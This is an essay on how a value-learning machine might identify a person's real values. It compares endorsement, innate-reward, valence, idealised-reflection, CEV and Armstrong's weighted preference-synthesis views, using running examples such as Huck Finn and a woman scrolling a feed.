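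Bennett thinks people can live by principles and still revise them in the light of their sympathies. His example is the poet Wilfred Owen, who entered the First World War as an enthusiastic soldier. After what he saw there, he stopped believing that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. An endorsement theorist can say that Huck's endorsement lacks authority because he has never reconsidered his principles in the light of his sympathies. On this view, his sympathy belongs among his values because he would endorse it if he did. The reply fits the chemist even better, since she did come to endorse her reason for leaving.

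The endorsement theorist can respond with other cases, such as Heinrich Himmler, whom Bennett also discusses. Himmler told his SS generals that they had to keep their human feelings while carrying out mass murder, and he suffered stomach convulsions that his physician attributed to a divided mind. His sympathies may have been shallow, but if they were deep, defenders of the whole-mind view have to say that he valued his victims' lives to some degree, even though he organised his career around killing them. Mark, a humanist, is a more ordinary case. He leads a seminar that teaches people to resist their negative feelings about gay couples, and he struggles with his own. If the feeling goes deep enough, Arpaly and Schroeder have to count it as partly his, and an endorsement theorist can fairly ask why his efforts to resist it don't disqualify it.

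Frankfurt's later writing suggests a shorter answer, that Huck resembles Lord Fawn and cannot bring himself to act against someone he cares about. This answer does not fit Huck well, because he despises himself for being unable to do it, whereas people who love, in Frankfurt's account, endorse the limits that love puts on what they can do.

Bennett's reply is good, but it makes a large concession, because Huck's actual endorsement no longer decides anything. The reply relies instead on an endorsement he would give under conditions he never meets, and the main evidence for that endorsement is the sick feeling he has in the canoe. Both schools would want a value learner to record that feeling. They still disagree about a desire that stays deep after every chance to reflect but that the agent never endorses. The endorsement theorist would disregard it, which seems right for Mark's discomfort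 but wrong for the puritan, if no amount of thinking would undo his upbringing.

### Innate reward

Butlin (2021), in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, points out that people treat things as valuable in many ways. They choose them, want them, judge them good and take pleasure in them, and their brains may also assign values to actions and outcomes below the level of the whole person. An engineer who wants a machine to learn human values has to specify which of these the machine should learn.

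Butlin considers human reward functions as a candidate. Rewards are the feedback from which an agent learns, so Butlin defines a person's reward function as her innate disposition to treat certain stimuli as good or bad when she learns what to value. Food, sex and some kinds of social contact count as positive, and injury and illness as negative. Ice cream, books and particular friends are not rewards in this sense, because people have to learn to value them. Butlin calls the innate values a person's most fundamental ones, because she learns all her other values from them and would have learned different values in other circumstances.

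They come first in the order of learning, but they don't necessarily matter most to her. The woman's sister is not in her reward function, although company of some kind probably is. A machine that served only that function would have no reason to prefer the sister to an equally rewarding stranger.

Butlin holds that a set of someone's values is a good target for alignment only if a life that scores highly on a measure derived from it would be good for that person. He checks candidates against philosophers' lists of what makes a life good, such as happiness, friendship, knowledge and achievement. He also uses Robert Nozick's Experience Machine, an imaginary device that gives people whatever simulated experiences they like. Many philosophers think a life inside it would not be good, so a target that gave such a life a high score would be suspect. This tests what a machine should serve, and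 a desire could fail the test and still be the person's own.

Human reward functions pass part of the test. If social rewards require real relationships, a high-reward life would contain good friends and family, plenty of food and little physical suffering. Psychologists also think people are intrinsically motivated to learn, explore and reach goals, and some researchers explain this by supposing that progress in learning is itself rewarding. If so, a high-reward life would include learning too.

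Butlin gives three grounds for pessimism, one of which is that the boundary between agent and environment is hard to draw in a human being. In the standard theory, the reward signal reaches the agent from outside, but a person's brain has to infer how rewarding a situation is from perception and generate the signal itself. The computer scientist Andrew Barto concludes that the theory's agent is something like a homunculus inside the mind. On that view, electrical stimulation of the brain could produce a high-reward life.

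It is also unclear how pleasure relates to reward. If pleasure is reward, any sufficiently pleasant life scores highly, including one in the Experience Machine. This does not follow if pleasure is only a signal of reward or one kind of reward among several.

The last is that people may not have reward functions at all. Researchers widely accept that the brain uses several systems to learn values, and if those systems use different reward functions, then the person has no single reward function. Reinforcement learning may also be a poor model of how people learn and choose. Of the three, this point most weakens the hope that neuroscience will settle which part of Huck reflects what he values, because neuroscience might only find the same division among the brain's learning systems.

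### How self-image shapes professed values

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who writes about the brain, uses the same mechanism to explain identification itself. In *Valence & Normativity* (Byrnes 2023), he proposes that the brain gives every thought a score, called its valence. A thought with positive valence tends to stay in mind and, if it is a plan, to lead to action. The brain drops a thought with negative valence and replaces it. Valence ultimately comes from innate drives, such as the drive to eat when hungry, and spreads through learning to whatever regularly precedes something good. Byrnes distinguishes these drives from goals, which people build from concepts they have learned. An innate drive is only a circuit that produces certain signals in certain situations.

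People can also think about themselves, and these thoughts have valence too. Byrnes's smoker sometimes finds the idea of a cigarette very attractive, but he finds the idea of himself having the urge unattractive because he notices that it keeps him from quitting. On this account, a desire is ego-dystonic when the thought of oneself having it has negative valence, and ego-syntonic when that thought has positive valence. Frankfurt's wanton would have no such thoughts about his desires, or none that affected him.

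Byrnes treats the valence of a thought as roughly a weighted average of the valences of its parts, with weights that depend on attention. Suppose the posts in the woman's feed have a valence of 4, and the idea of herself as someone who scrolls all evening has a valence of −2. If a share $a$ of her attention is on the posts and the rest is on herself, the thought of scrolling has the valence

$$4a-2(1-a)=6a-2,$$

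which is positive whenever more than a third of her attention is on the posts. In bed with the phone in her hand, $a$ might be 0.8, and the result is 2.8. When a friend asks about her evenings, it might be 0.2, and the result is −0.8. She scrolls at night and disapproves of it over lunch, and on neither occasion is she pretending. (In a revision of June 2026, Byrnes limits the averaging to the brain's learned guess about valence. Innate drives can override the guess, which is how someone can enjoy the thought of a hated enemy's defeat.)

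This explains why the values people profess tend to be nicer than their conduct. Someone who announces that she will quit naturally thinks about how she will come across, while actually quitting is far off and has less influence on what she says. Byrnes thinks this happens even when the speaker fully intends to follow through. He still defines a person's values, roughly, as what she says they are when asked, and he regards the question of definition as mostly verbal. A man who says he values being a good friend may be a bad one, but the value still makes a difference if he feels guilty, makes excuses or avoids the subject. Byrnes would conclude that the man had been lying or confused only if he did none of these.

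Byrnes believes that people have a strong innate drive to feel liked or admired by those they themselves like and admire, and that this drive for social approval produces a substantial share of their ego-syntonic desires without their realising it. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he splits the reward from a hypothetical brain circuit for compassion and spite into four streams, for sympathy, approval, schadenfreude and provocation. Its sequel, *Social drives 2*, traces behaviours such as enforcing norms and seeking status to the approval stream. The details are not settled, and Byrnes has marked an earlier post, *Valence & Social Status*, as deprecated. In the discussion of *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he also writes that he has strong concerns that this kind of reward would not work in a very capable AI, though he has no proof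 that it would fail.

If Byrnes is broadly right about people, what someone identifies with depends partly on whom she wants to impress. Those people need not be respectable, and Byrnes mentions a mafioso who is proud of his immorality. Even alone in bed, the woman can imagine how she would look to people she admires, so she need not be playing to an audience, as Caplan supposed she was.

Endorsed desires may be no less her own. On Byrnes's account, wanting justice for the oppressed and wanting to sit down after standing too long are the same kind of desire, and both go back to innate drives. The desire to scroll therefore has no purer origin than the wish to stop. Huck's case is complicated in the same way. His conscience reflects the opinions of Missouri, but his resolve to turn Jim in weakens in the canoe when Jim tells him what a good friend he is, so approval may have influenced both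 his conscience and his reluctance to follow it.

### Fallible beliefs about one's values

The alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell propose that people do not know their own values directly, but have beliefs about them, which can be false, and treat reward as evidence. On this proposal, a person's values are whatever her brain takes to underlie her rewards, often indirectly. A pleasant evening on the feed is then evidence that she values something about it, but that evidence can be misleading.

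Probability theory makes the idea easier to see. Let $V$ be the hypothesis that the feed is among the things the woman values, and $r$ the observation that she enjoyed it tonight. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(V\mid r)=\frac{P(r\mid V)\,P(V)}{P(r\mid V)\,P(V)+P(r\mid \text{not }V)\,P(\text{not }V)}.$$

Suppose she starts with $P(V)=0.5$ and expects to enjoy the evening with probability 0.9 if she values the feed and 0.3 if she does not. One enjoyable evening raises her confidence to 0.75. If she then learns that engineers tuned the feed so that people enjoy it whether or not it does anything they care about, the probability that she would enjoy the evening without valuing the feed also rises to 0.9. Her confidence falls back to 0.5, and no number of enjoyable evenings would change it. Wentworth says something similar about heroin, which he regards as a case where the reward stream sends inaccurate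 signals.

Byrnes objected that this makes too many things into values. An itchy man desires to scratch his nose, but it would be odd to say that he values scratching it. Byrnes prefers to call something a value only if both the thing and the thought of oneself pursuing it are attractive. Someone who lies in bed when he is late for work desires the soft pillow, but dislikes the idea of himself lying there. Wentworth disagreed about the nose because he thinks an AI with the right values should scratch it, other things being equal. He therefore counts scratching it as a value, though a very small one.

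Byrnes answered that he would be just as happy if the AI made the itch go away. But if he badly wanted children, he would not want the AI to solve the problem by removing that desire. This is close to asking whether a person would mind a desire fading, and it distinguishes the itch from the desire for children. Another participant was less convinced by the pillow example. If someone replaced the pillow with a wooden log, the sleeper would be quite pleased with the idea of himself getting the pillow back. Comfort may therefore be one of his values, but one that punctuality should outweigh on a weekday morning.

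Wentworth agreed that reflective thoughts are a big part of how people recognise their values, but he explained this differently from Byrnes. In Wentworth's account, if something is really valuable to a person, she should expect to find both the thing and the idea of herself doing it rewarding. If only one is rewarding, she has reason to be suspicious. Her rewards may be misleading her, as with heroin, or the people around her may be reinforcing things that are not good for her, and she can't tell which from the mismatch alone.

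That seems a better account of Huck than a rule that always trusts his conscience or always trusts his heart. He found the thought of helping Jim unbearable, yet he could not do otherwise, and he took this as proof that he was weak. He never considered that his upbringing in Missouri might have given him false beliefs about his own values. This leaves open Byrnes's question of what a machine should do for someone who finds an action appealing under one description and unappealing under another. More evidence might resolve the conflict, but only if there is a definite fact about what she values. Butlin's doubt about whether people have a single reward function applies here too. If several systems in the brain produce her rewards, she could learn everything about them and still find more than one set of values.

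## What an agent would endorse after ideal reflection

Bennett's defence of endorsement relied on what Huck would endorse if he reconsidered his principles. On the ideal-reflection view, which generalises this idea, a person's values are what she would endorse if she knew more, imagined things more vividly and reasoned better, even if she endorses something else now.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who finds this view appealing but has come to doubt it, gives several examples of present attitudes that seem mistaken. Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unconscious robot, and he would stop caring if he knew. Betty is passionate about a cause because she wants to impress a friend, and she would reject the passion if she realised this. Harriet has a sadistic desire for a colleague to fail and suffer, and wishes she did not have it. On the endorsement view, Harriet's desire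 is already excluded from what she values, but Alfred's desire and Betty's passion still count as part of what they value.

### Lewis on desiring to desire

Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value* (first read in 1989), defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. *What Would Lewis Do?* (Nolan, 2021) explains that, for Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it, and conditions are ideal when a person is fully acquainted with the thing in imagination. "We" means the speaker and anyone who shares the speaker's disposition, so if nobody else shares it, someone who talks about values speaks only for himself.

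The woman with the feed wishes she wanted to spend her evenings reading. For Lewis, this means she values reading, but it does not settle whether reading is a value for her. To find out, she would have to accurately imagine a winter of such evenings, including the dull novels and the news she would miss from her cousins. If she would still wish she wanted to spend her evenings that way, reading is a value for her.

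Lewis needs the second order because people can desire things they don't value at all, as the unwilling addict does. His definition also gives a reason not to go higher. If valuing something is desiring to desire it, then a third-order desire is only a desire to value it. A man who marries into a family of opera lovers may wish he longed to love opera, although he has no such longing. He would like to value opera but doesn't yet, and on a third-order account he would wrongly count as valuing it.

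Frankfurt's doctor wants to crave the drug only to understand his patients, and nobody would say that he values the drug. The definition therefore has to exclude people who want to have a desire merely because having it would be useful.

According to Pigden's *Desiring to Desire*, Bertrand Russell proposed a version of this idea long before Lewis, in an 1897 paper to a secret Cambridge society. G. E. Moore attacked it in *Principia Ethica* (1903), arguing that anyone can sensibly ask whether what we desire to desire is good. If "good" meant "what we desire ...", he thought, the answer would be obvious to everyone who understood the question.

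Pigden rejects this argument because it assumes that competent speakers can always tell when two expressions mean the same thing. If they could, no analysis of a concept would be informative. But he thinks a weaker version survives. If some competent speakers can conceive of one expression applying without the other, that is evidence, though not proof, that the two differ in meaning. In his example, human beings spread through the galaxy and ruin every planet they reach. It might be good, from the point of view of the universe, if they died out before doing so. Yet even ideal human beings would surely still want to want their own survival.

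This is a fair objection to Lewis's account of what is good, but a much weaker one to an account of what people value, since a species could have values that are bad for the rest of the galaxy. An engineer could use the definition to identify what people value, but would still have to ask whether a machine ought to serve those values.

The engineer would also lack some information. Lewis thought that values are too diverse and conflicting to measure on one scale, and Nolan notes that the 1989 paper gives no account of how to balance them. A machine might learn that reading and her sister are both values for the woman without learning how much reading she should give up for a phone call with her sister. In letters from 1991, Lewis also distinguished between promoting a value in the world, as a machine could do by making self-control more common, and trying to have it oneself, which a machine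 can't do for the woman.

### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Lewis was writing about what values are, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, proposed something similar as a goal for a superintelligent machine in "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004). The machine would work out what people would want under better conditions and act on that where the answer was clear enough. In his simplest example, someone wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. She guesses wrongly and asks for box A, but in a sense she wants box B. Yudkowsky calls what she wants in this sense her volition, which is different from Frankfurt's second-order volition.

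His definition is a single long sentence about what humanity would wish for. It consists of eight conditions.

| Clause | What it asks the machine to do | Does it appeal to what people wish they wanted? |
|---|---|---|
| If we "knew more" | Correct mistakes of fact, as with the boxes | No |
| "Thought faster" | Follow arguments that people lack the time to finish | No |
| "Were more the people we wished we were" | Give people more of the character and desires they would like to have | Yes |
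| "Had grown up farther together" | Allow for what people would learn from longer contact with one another | No |
| Where the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges" | Rely on results that different ways of extrapolating agree on | No |
| Where our wishes "cohere rather than interfere" | Favour wishes that support one another over wishes that cancel out | No |
| "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" | Use the method of extrapolation that people would want | Yes, about the method |
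| "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" | Read the results as people would want | Yes, about the reading |

The third clause comes closest to Frankfurt and Lewis. Lewis asks what the woman would desire to desire, and leaves the desires she has in place. Yudkowsky first imagines that she no longer feels the pull of the feed and then asks what she would want, a step that neither Frankfurt nor Lewis proposed. This imagined woman might well want something the actual woman never asked for. With no pull to resist, she might see no point in the thirty minutes either, delete the app and lose touch with her cousins.

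The sentence also doesn't give an order for the changes, and the order can matter a great deal. Huck wishes he had the strength to turn Jim in. If the machine first makes him more the person he wishes he were, his sympathy fades. He could then learn any number of facts about slavery without being moved by them. If he learns more first, while he still feels sick at the thought of betraying Jim, he may stop wishing to be that kind of person. Let $K$ be the change that gives someone more knowledge, and $W$ the change that makes them more like the person they wish to be. For Huck $h$,

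$$K(W(h))\neq W(K(h)).$$

Yudkowsky's clause about convergence applies here. The two results disagree about Jim, so a machine that followed the clause would not rely on either. That is a sensible precaution for a very powerful machine. But it doesn't help anyone learn what Huck values, and in the canoe, doing nothing also has consequences for Jim.

### What could make one procedure the right one

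Carlsmith's objections start from the fact that the ideal-reflection view makes the result of reflection correct by definition. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) describes a comparison that the philosopher David Enoch used to make a similar point. Replacing a watch's flat battery makes the watch more reliable because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery could not make the reading wrong, so accuracy would be no reason to replace it. Likewise, if reflection determines a person's values, nobody can pick the best way of reflecting by checking which one gets her values right.

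Carlsmith considers when such a check would be possible. If a robot's programmers had written the goal "maximise paperclips" in a particular place in its code, they could make the robot far more knowledgeable and then check that it still had the same goal. But they could also read the goal directly, so they would learn nothing about the robot's values from idealising it. Humans seem to have no such place where their values are written down, which is why philosophers turn to idealisation and also why they can't check the result.

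He illustrates the difficulty with a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would make her an egoist too. The book contains no falsehoods or logical errors. Reading it might amount to brainwashing, or it might show people a more compelling way to live. After reading it, she would certainly believe it had shown her a better way to live, but that doesn't help her decide whether her ideal self is someone who has read it.

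In a second case, which Carlsmith credits to Carl Shulman, people spend time in a machine that produces bliss. They regularly come to think that time in the machine is the highest good, because the reward it gives their brains is so strong. This is the same kind of reward they get from travel, good food or falling in love. Someone who now cares more about other things than about pleasure learns that she would change her mind too. The machine might give her an addiction that she would then endorse, or she might discover something whose value she had underestimated. Under a rule of always trusting the person who is better acquainted with the experience, she should enter the machine.

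One possible test is whether the influence would have worked regardless of its content. If an orator could convince an audience of anything, the fact that he convinced them of one particular thing should carry little weight. But people also grow attached to whatever town they grow up in, and few regard this attachment as the result of manipulation. The test also fails to flag the novel, which may work because of its content.

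A person's values could also depend on the order in which she learned things, even if she eventually learned everything. Chance events shape people's values in ordinary life, too. In Carlsmith's example, a man meets a woman who loves the Stoics and is about to start a medical residency in another state. He moves there with her, reads Seneca and makes friends with libertarians. Had he met someone else that year, he would have ended up with other friends and probably other opinions. More information might eventually cancel out the effects of such accidents, but nobody has shown that it would.

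Full information creates a further problem, because a human brain could not hold it. Carlsmith imagines a descendant of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This larger self's favourite world consists of patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. The patterns compute something he can't explain to the original Carlsmith, though he compares it to happiness and then to abstract jazz. He says the closest short answer to whether it is conscious is no. The original Carlsmith could instead create a world of happy puppies, but the larger self tells him this would be a terrible mistake. Few people deciding whether to put down an old dog would consult a galaxy-sized mind that had developed out of the dog, and it is hard to know whether the original Carlsmith should listen to his larger self.

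This last objection depends on taking "full information" literally. The woman can find out what a month without the feed is like and remain much the same person. But a defender who accepts only moderate improvements has to say how much is enough, and any limit is hard to justify if the result is supposed to define her values. Carlsmith says that choosing a limit feels like a game of naming the largest number. If someone proposes having ten copies of him think for a thousand years, he wonders why not a hundred.

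### The authority of wishes about oneself

A natural answer is to let each person choose how to be idealised. The right way to idealise the woman would then be the way she trusts, which is roughly what Yudkowsky's last two clauses require. This fits the spirit of the view because it relies only on her own attitudes. But it also gives some of those attitudes authority over all the others, and Carlsmith asks what justifies that authority.

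Harriet wants her colleague to suffer, and she also wants not to have that desire. If her ideal self is the person she wishes she were, the second desire eliminates the first. Yet both desires are hers, and the sadistic one may be older, stronger and more closely connected to the rest of her character. Sobel notes that Michael Smith made a similar complaint about Humean theories of reasons, which Smith thinks have no good grounds for preferring second-order desires to whichever desire is strongest.

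Most people want Harriet's better wish to override her sadism, but partly because it is the nicer of the two. Another Harriet might be fond of her colleague but wish to be more ruthless, because she admires ruthless people. A rule that lets such wishes override an agent's other desires would remove the first Harriet's sadism, but it would also remove the second Harriet's affection and Huck's sympathy.

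A version of Watson's regress objection to Frankfurt also applies here, with procedures for reflection in place of desires. The woman may trust a certain way of reflecting, but she could be wrong to trust it, so it seems she should reflect on that trust too, which again requires some way of reflecting. Frankfurt's eventual answer, satisfaction, does even worse against this regress. Someone who had been manipulated into caring above all about paperclips might be perfectly satisfied, and might say the manipulation showed her what matters. Carlsmith concludes that a procedure can too easily produce a person who approves of it.

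People can also be mistaken about how best to reflect, in ways that only their ordinary attitudes reveal. The woman might believe that she thinks most clearly on long silent retreats. If she learned that a year of them would leave her indifferent to her sister, she could reasonably conclude that retreats are a bad guide. She would be using her love for her sister to judge her opinion about reflection. A rule that always ranked that opinion above her other attitudes would forbid this, although people often use what they care about to revise their views on how to think.

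Many versions of the view also require an ideal self to have coherent preferences. One reason is that someone who prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles and Los Angeles to New York could pay to exchange her ticket again and again and end up with the one she started with. But coherence can also require a person to give up something she cherishes. Carlsmith asks why consistency, if it is one of the things she values, should be able to eliminate her other values instead of being weighed against them. He suspects there is more to say in favour of consistency, but does not elaborate.

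Wishes about oneself are still some evidence of what an agent values. Harriet's wish is about her sadistic desire in particular, so it expresses a view of the conflict, which the desire does not. A learner that ignored the wish would miss something important about her. The objection only rules out letting the wish override the desire merely because it is about the desire.

### Sobel's reason for idealising

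Enoch, whose watch comparison Sobel describes, drew a stronger conclusion than Carlsmith. He argued that anyone who grounds a person's good in her desires should use her actual desires. In his view, philosophers' only reason for switching to idealised desires is that they give more believable results, which suggests that these philosophers already have some other standard of what is good for people.

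Sobel replies that there is a simpler reason for idealizing: it gives the person an accurate idea of what she is choosing. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, but they are incompatible and the marriage would be miserable. She wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it. A desire that persists once the person accurately understands its object is, in a better sense, a desire for that object.

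He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers clean her palate between samples and change the order, so that toothpaste doesn't spoil the first one. They can do this without any idea which flavour should win. So we can have good reasons to improve a procedure even when there is no independently correct answer for it to find. The facts the testers rely on are about how the flavours taste to her.

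Sobel also uses Enoch's starting point against him. Actual desires were supposed to be attractive because they connect a person with her good in a way she would not find alien. But she is alienated from some of her actual desires. The woman is more at odds with her desire to scroll than with most of the desires she would form if she were better informed. Parents who tell a child to try something because he might like it are hardly imposing an alien good on him.

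This is a convincing answer to Enoch, and it supports both Lewis's requirement of imaginative acquaintance and Yudkowsky's "knew more". It gives much less support to "were more the people we wished we were". Harriet may know exactly how her colleague would suffer and still want it, so accurately understanding what she desires does not resolve her conflict.

It also helps only partly with the novel and the bliss machine. Someone who followed Sobel could ask that the reader become equally vividly acquainted with the altruist's life before making up her mind, which seems fair. But acquaintance with one option can spoil acquaintance with another. If the machine makes every other pleasure seem faint, a person who has used it can no longer tell what a walk or a dinner would otherwise have been like for her. She can't reset her experience the way the ice-cream testers clean their palates between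 samples. Sobel himself raised this kind of problem in the 1990s. Someone who has already kissed many people cannot find out what another first kiss would have been like. He still counts this problem among the serious objections to theories that require full information.

### Improving in small steps

A participant in the online discussion of Carlsmith's essay suggested giving up the search for one perfect procedure. A person can often identify a slightly better-placed version of herself whom she would trust more than she trusts herself now. That version can then choose the next improvement, and so on. Another reader pointed out that the first steps are usually mundane. Someone struggling with a hard problem while tired and cold should start by getting warm and going to sleep.

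The woman could do this without any philosophy. At eleven at night she agrees to wait until breakfast to decide about her limit. At breakfast she chooses to try a week without the feed, and at the end of the week she decides whether to try a month or go back to it.

This avoids relying on approval that a change itself produces, because each change needs the consent of the person who has not yet undergone it. The woman manipulated into loving paperclips approves of the manipulation afterwards, but she would not have agreed to it beforehand. The altruist can decline to read the novel, and the galaxy-sized self has no authority until a long series of more familiar selves has chosen to become more like him. Carlsmith thought this was a reasonable form of idealisation to defer to.

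However, requiring consent beforehand protects people's mistakes as well as their insights. If someone had offered Huck a book that would turn him into an abolitionist, he would probably have refused it as wicked, for much the same reason the altruist refuses the novel. A series of small steps might still get him there, but only if none of them looked to him like a step towards abolitionism. Small steps can also add up to a large change, so the woman might approve of each one and still be horrified by the last version of herself if she could see it now.

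How much of this risk to accept may depend on how settled a person's values are. A reader of the essay argued that people who are unsure what they care about have little to lose from further reflection, while those with firm convictions could lose something they think worth fighting for. That seems right as advice, though a person can hold a mistaken conviction fairly firmly, as Huck did about property.

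The participant who proposed small steps offered them as a useful rule of thumb and agreed that they don't work as a definition of value. Once a person has dealt with the most obvious problems, such as exhaustion, she still has to decide which further changes count as improvements. Even the early steps aren't neutral, because each can shift the balance between her conflicting desires. If she leaves the question of scrolling until breakfast, she decides it when she disapproves of scrolling rather than at eleven at night, when she enjoys it.

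## Weighing endorsement against other preferences: Armstrong's synthesis

A machine could count both the woman's enjoyment of the feed at night and her disapproval of it at breakfast, and give each a weight. On the weighted-synthesis view, a desire counts for more if the person endorses it and for less if she disowns it, but a strong enough desire can still outweigh her disapproval.

Stuart Armstrong, who had shown with Mindermann that behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences, developed this view in the most detail. His 2019 research agenda describes how a machine could combine a person's preferences into a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. The combination includes her meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have or how to combine them. Armstrong gave the approach at least a 10 percent chance of leading to a safe AI, and a 95 percent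 chance of producing ideas that would help other approaches.

He wants the result to be adequate and doesn't expect it to be ideal. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018), an earlier version of his proposal, sets two conditions for adequacy. The result must not lead to anything the person would now consider a disaster, and any strong value or meta-value of hers must strongly influence it unless her other values point firmly the other way. Endorsement therefore influences the result, but her other values can outweigh it.

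### Looking for preferences in mental models

Armstrong looks for preferences in what people think. Someone planning to see a film might imagine going with and without a friend, and judge that going with the friend would be better. He calls this judgement a partial preference. It compares two situations that differ in one respect and ignores nearly everything else in the world. The woman scrolling the feed might prefer ten more minutes of it to none, and waking up rested to waking up tired.

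In the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong supports this choice by pointing out that people who lie about what they want generally know they are lying. They say one option is better while picturing the other as better. So there is a fact about whether Caplan's drinker is lying when he says he would rather have his family than his whiskey. Still, Armstrong accepts that calling these inner judgements "preferences" is an assumption designers have to make, and that nothing in the brain requires it.

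A machine would also have to work out what a person's thoughts are about. Armstrong would test each interpretation by what it predicts. If a pattern of brain activity is supposed to represent hunger, it should help predict when the person will eat. If it predicts sex instead, the interpretation is wrong. The machine also needs a weight for each partial preference, based on how strongly the person feels it compared with her others.

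### Brief hypothetical questions

At any moment people are thinking about very few of their preferences, so the machine has to consider what they would think if something brought the others to mind. *One-step hypothetical preferences*, also by Armstrong, describes short interruptions, such as an email or a friend's question, that lead someone to picture a situation and judge it. The question can be strange, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. But it must be brief and the first such question in perhaps a week, because a long series of questions could change the person's values. Nobody could ask one person thousands of questions under these conditions, so the machine would have to estimate most of the answers.

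The answers will depend on how the questions are worded. In a 2018 post, Armstrong imagines someone with no opinion about liposuction who turns against it if he first hears it described as a way for lazy people to cheat, but has no objection if he hears that efficient people use it to save effort. When a reader asked whether such questions reveal hidden preferences or force people to make up new ones, Armstrong answered that they do a bit of both. He expects the answers to contradict one another but thinks the pattern of contradictions is informative too.

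A reader of Armstrong's *A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (2019) asked whether the first answer might be the unreliable one. The worry is reasonable in the woman's case, since her first answer at eleven at night may be that she wants ten more minutes. Armstrong's rule protects her from a questioner who talks her into something, but it also discards what she might have worked out by thinking longer.

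### Generalising and adding

The machine then groups similar partial preferences and extends them to situations the person has never considered. A fear of being mugged in an alley might become a general dislike of violence and theft. Some concepts, such as "natural" in a preference for natural products, do not extend well. Someone who uses the word may be thinking of products that are healthy, traditional and free of pollution, and the machine can apply these ideas to a new technology more easily than "natural" itself. Armstrong also gives less weight to preferences about extreme situations, where a person's usual concepts may stop making sense.

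Before adding the preferences together, the machine has to put them on a common scale. One of Armstrong's methods gives the best possible outcome under each preference a score of 1 and the average outcome a score of 0. The machine then multiplies each score by the weight of its preference and adds up the results. Armstrong hopes to get these weights, which Frankfurt's account had no source for, from how strongly people feel. He expects the sum to produce compromises, because two preferences are rarely exact opposites. An altruist with murderous urges, for example, could do charity work and play aggressive online games.

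### The feed with numbers

Suppose that by this stage scrolling has a weight of 6 and sleep has a weight of 4. If the woman has to give all of her last two hours to one of them, scrolling gives the higher sum. But she also wishes she felt no pull towards the feed. In Armstrong's procedure, the machine first combines her meta-preferences, then uses the result to raise or lower the weights of the preferences they are about. A strong meta-preference might halve the weight of scrolling, so that sleep wins by 4 to 3, while a weak one might cut it by only a fifth, leaving scrolling ahead by 4.8 to 4. These adjustments are illustrative, because Armstrong leaves the exact rule open.

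She could also divide the two hours. The last column of the table assumes that her satisfaction from each activity grows with the square root of the time she gives it, so the first few minutes matter most.

| Her meta-preference | Weight of scrolling | Weight of sleep | If she must choose one | If she divides two hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | Scrolling | 83 minutes of scrolling |
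| Weak, cuts scrolling by a fifth | 4.8 | 4 | Scrolling | 71 minutes |
| Strong, halves scrolling | 3 | 4 | Sleep | 43 minutes |

Her disapproval would have to cut the weight of scrolling by about 62 percent to produce the thirty minutes she asks for. An endorsement theorist who gave disowned desires no weight would send her straight to bed in every row where she disapproves, which is also not what she asked for. Armstrong says that small changes in the rule may change the outcome a great deal but should not make it much worse, since no version should be disastrous. That standard is sensible for a machine that might reshape the world, but it is less help to the woman, who wants to know whether to choose an early night or a late one when neither would be a disaster.

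*Full toy model for preference learning* (2019) uses a different rule. Armstrong imagines a robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins. Its preferences about the bins have weights between 9 and 20, and its two preferences about the conveyor belt have weights of 2 and 1. The robot also has a meta-preference of weight 2 that only the bins should matter. This subtracts up to 2 from each belt preference, which reduces both to zero. Another meta-preference, of weight 1, is for treating eggs and cubes alike. It lowers the robot's strongest preference about cubes from 20 to 19 and raises the matching one about eggs from 17 to 18, so the robot still cares slightly more about cubes.

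Subtracting disapproval from a desire's strength can remove the desire completely, which Frankfurt thought was right for the father's sudden urge to kill his son. But the amount of disapproval that removes a faint desire will barely affect an overwhelming one. A parent with forceful intrusive thoughts would need to disapprove of them just as forcefully before the machine ignored them. Most such parents do, but it seems wrong that whether the machine ignores the thoughts should depend on how strongly the parent disapproves.

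In both posts, a desire's weight can fall to zero but not below it, because Armstrong holds that disapproving of a desire differs from wanting the opposite. A man who doesn't want to care about being slim doesn't necessarily want to be fat. If the woman entirely disowned her desire to scroll, the machine would have no reason to show her the feed, but her disapproval would not make every minute she spent on it a harm.

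### Preferences about oneself

Armstrong treats preferences about what sort of person to be separately from preferences about the world. For example, someone may want to understand black holes herself and also want somebody, whoever it is, to understand them. Armstrong's utility function covers the state of the person as well as the world, so it can distinguish an addict who stays sober with the cabinet open from one who stays sober only because it is locked.

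He thinks that simply adding identity preferences together could destroy some of them. He is happy to work only on poverty, or only on preventing human extinction, if that does the most good. But he also wants to be generous and to read interesting books, and he would complain if he ended up never doing one of them. For preferences like these, he suggests a smooth minimum, which depends mostly on whichever is doing worse:

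$$S=\frac{U_1e^{-U_1}+U_2e^{-U_2}}{e^{-U_1}+e^{-U_2}}.$$

Suppose the woman has ten free hours a week and wants to be both a reader and a good sister. Each hour of reading adds 1.1 to $U_1$, and each hour with her sister adds 1 to $U_2$. Ten hours of reading give a sum of 11, while five hours of each give 10.5, so maximising the sum would mean neglecting her sister. The smooth minimum is almost 0 if she only reads and about 5.2 if she divides the time equally, so maximising it would mean doing both.

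Armstrong is also less willing to let disapproval remove an identity preference. He suggests lowering its priority instead, since a trait can be an important part of who someone is even if she disapproves of it. This brings him close to the whole-mind view, at least for someone like the puritan, who disowns something central to himself. The woman's disapproval of her scrolling can therefore reduce its weight to zero if the scrolling counts as a preference about the world, but not if it counts as part of who she is.

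### Why the higher level does not always win

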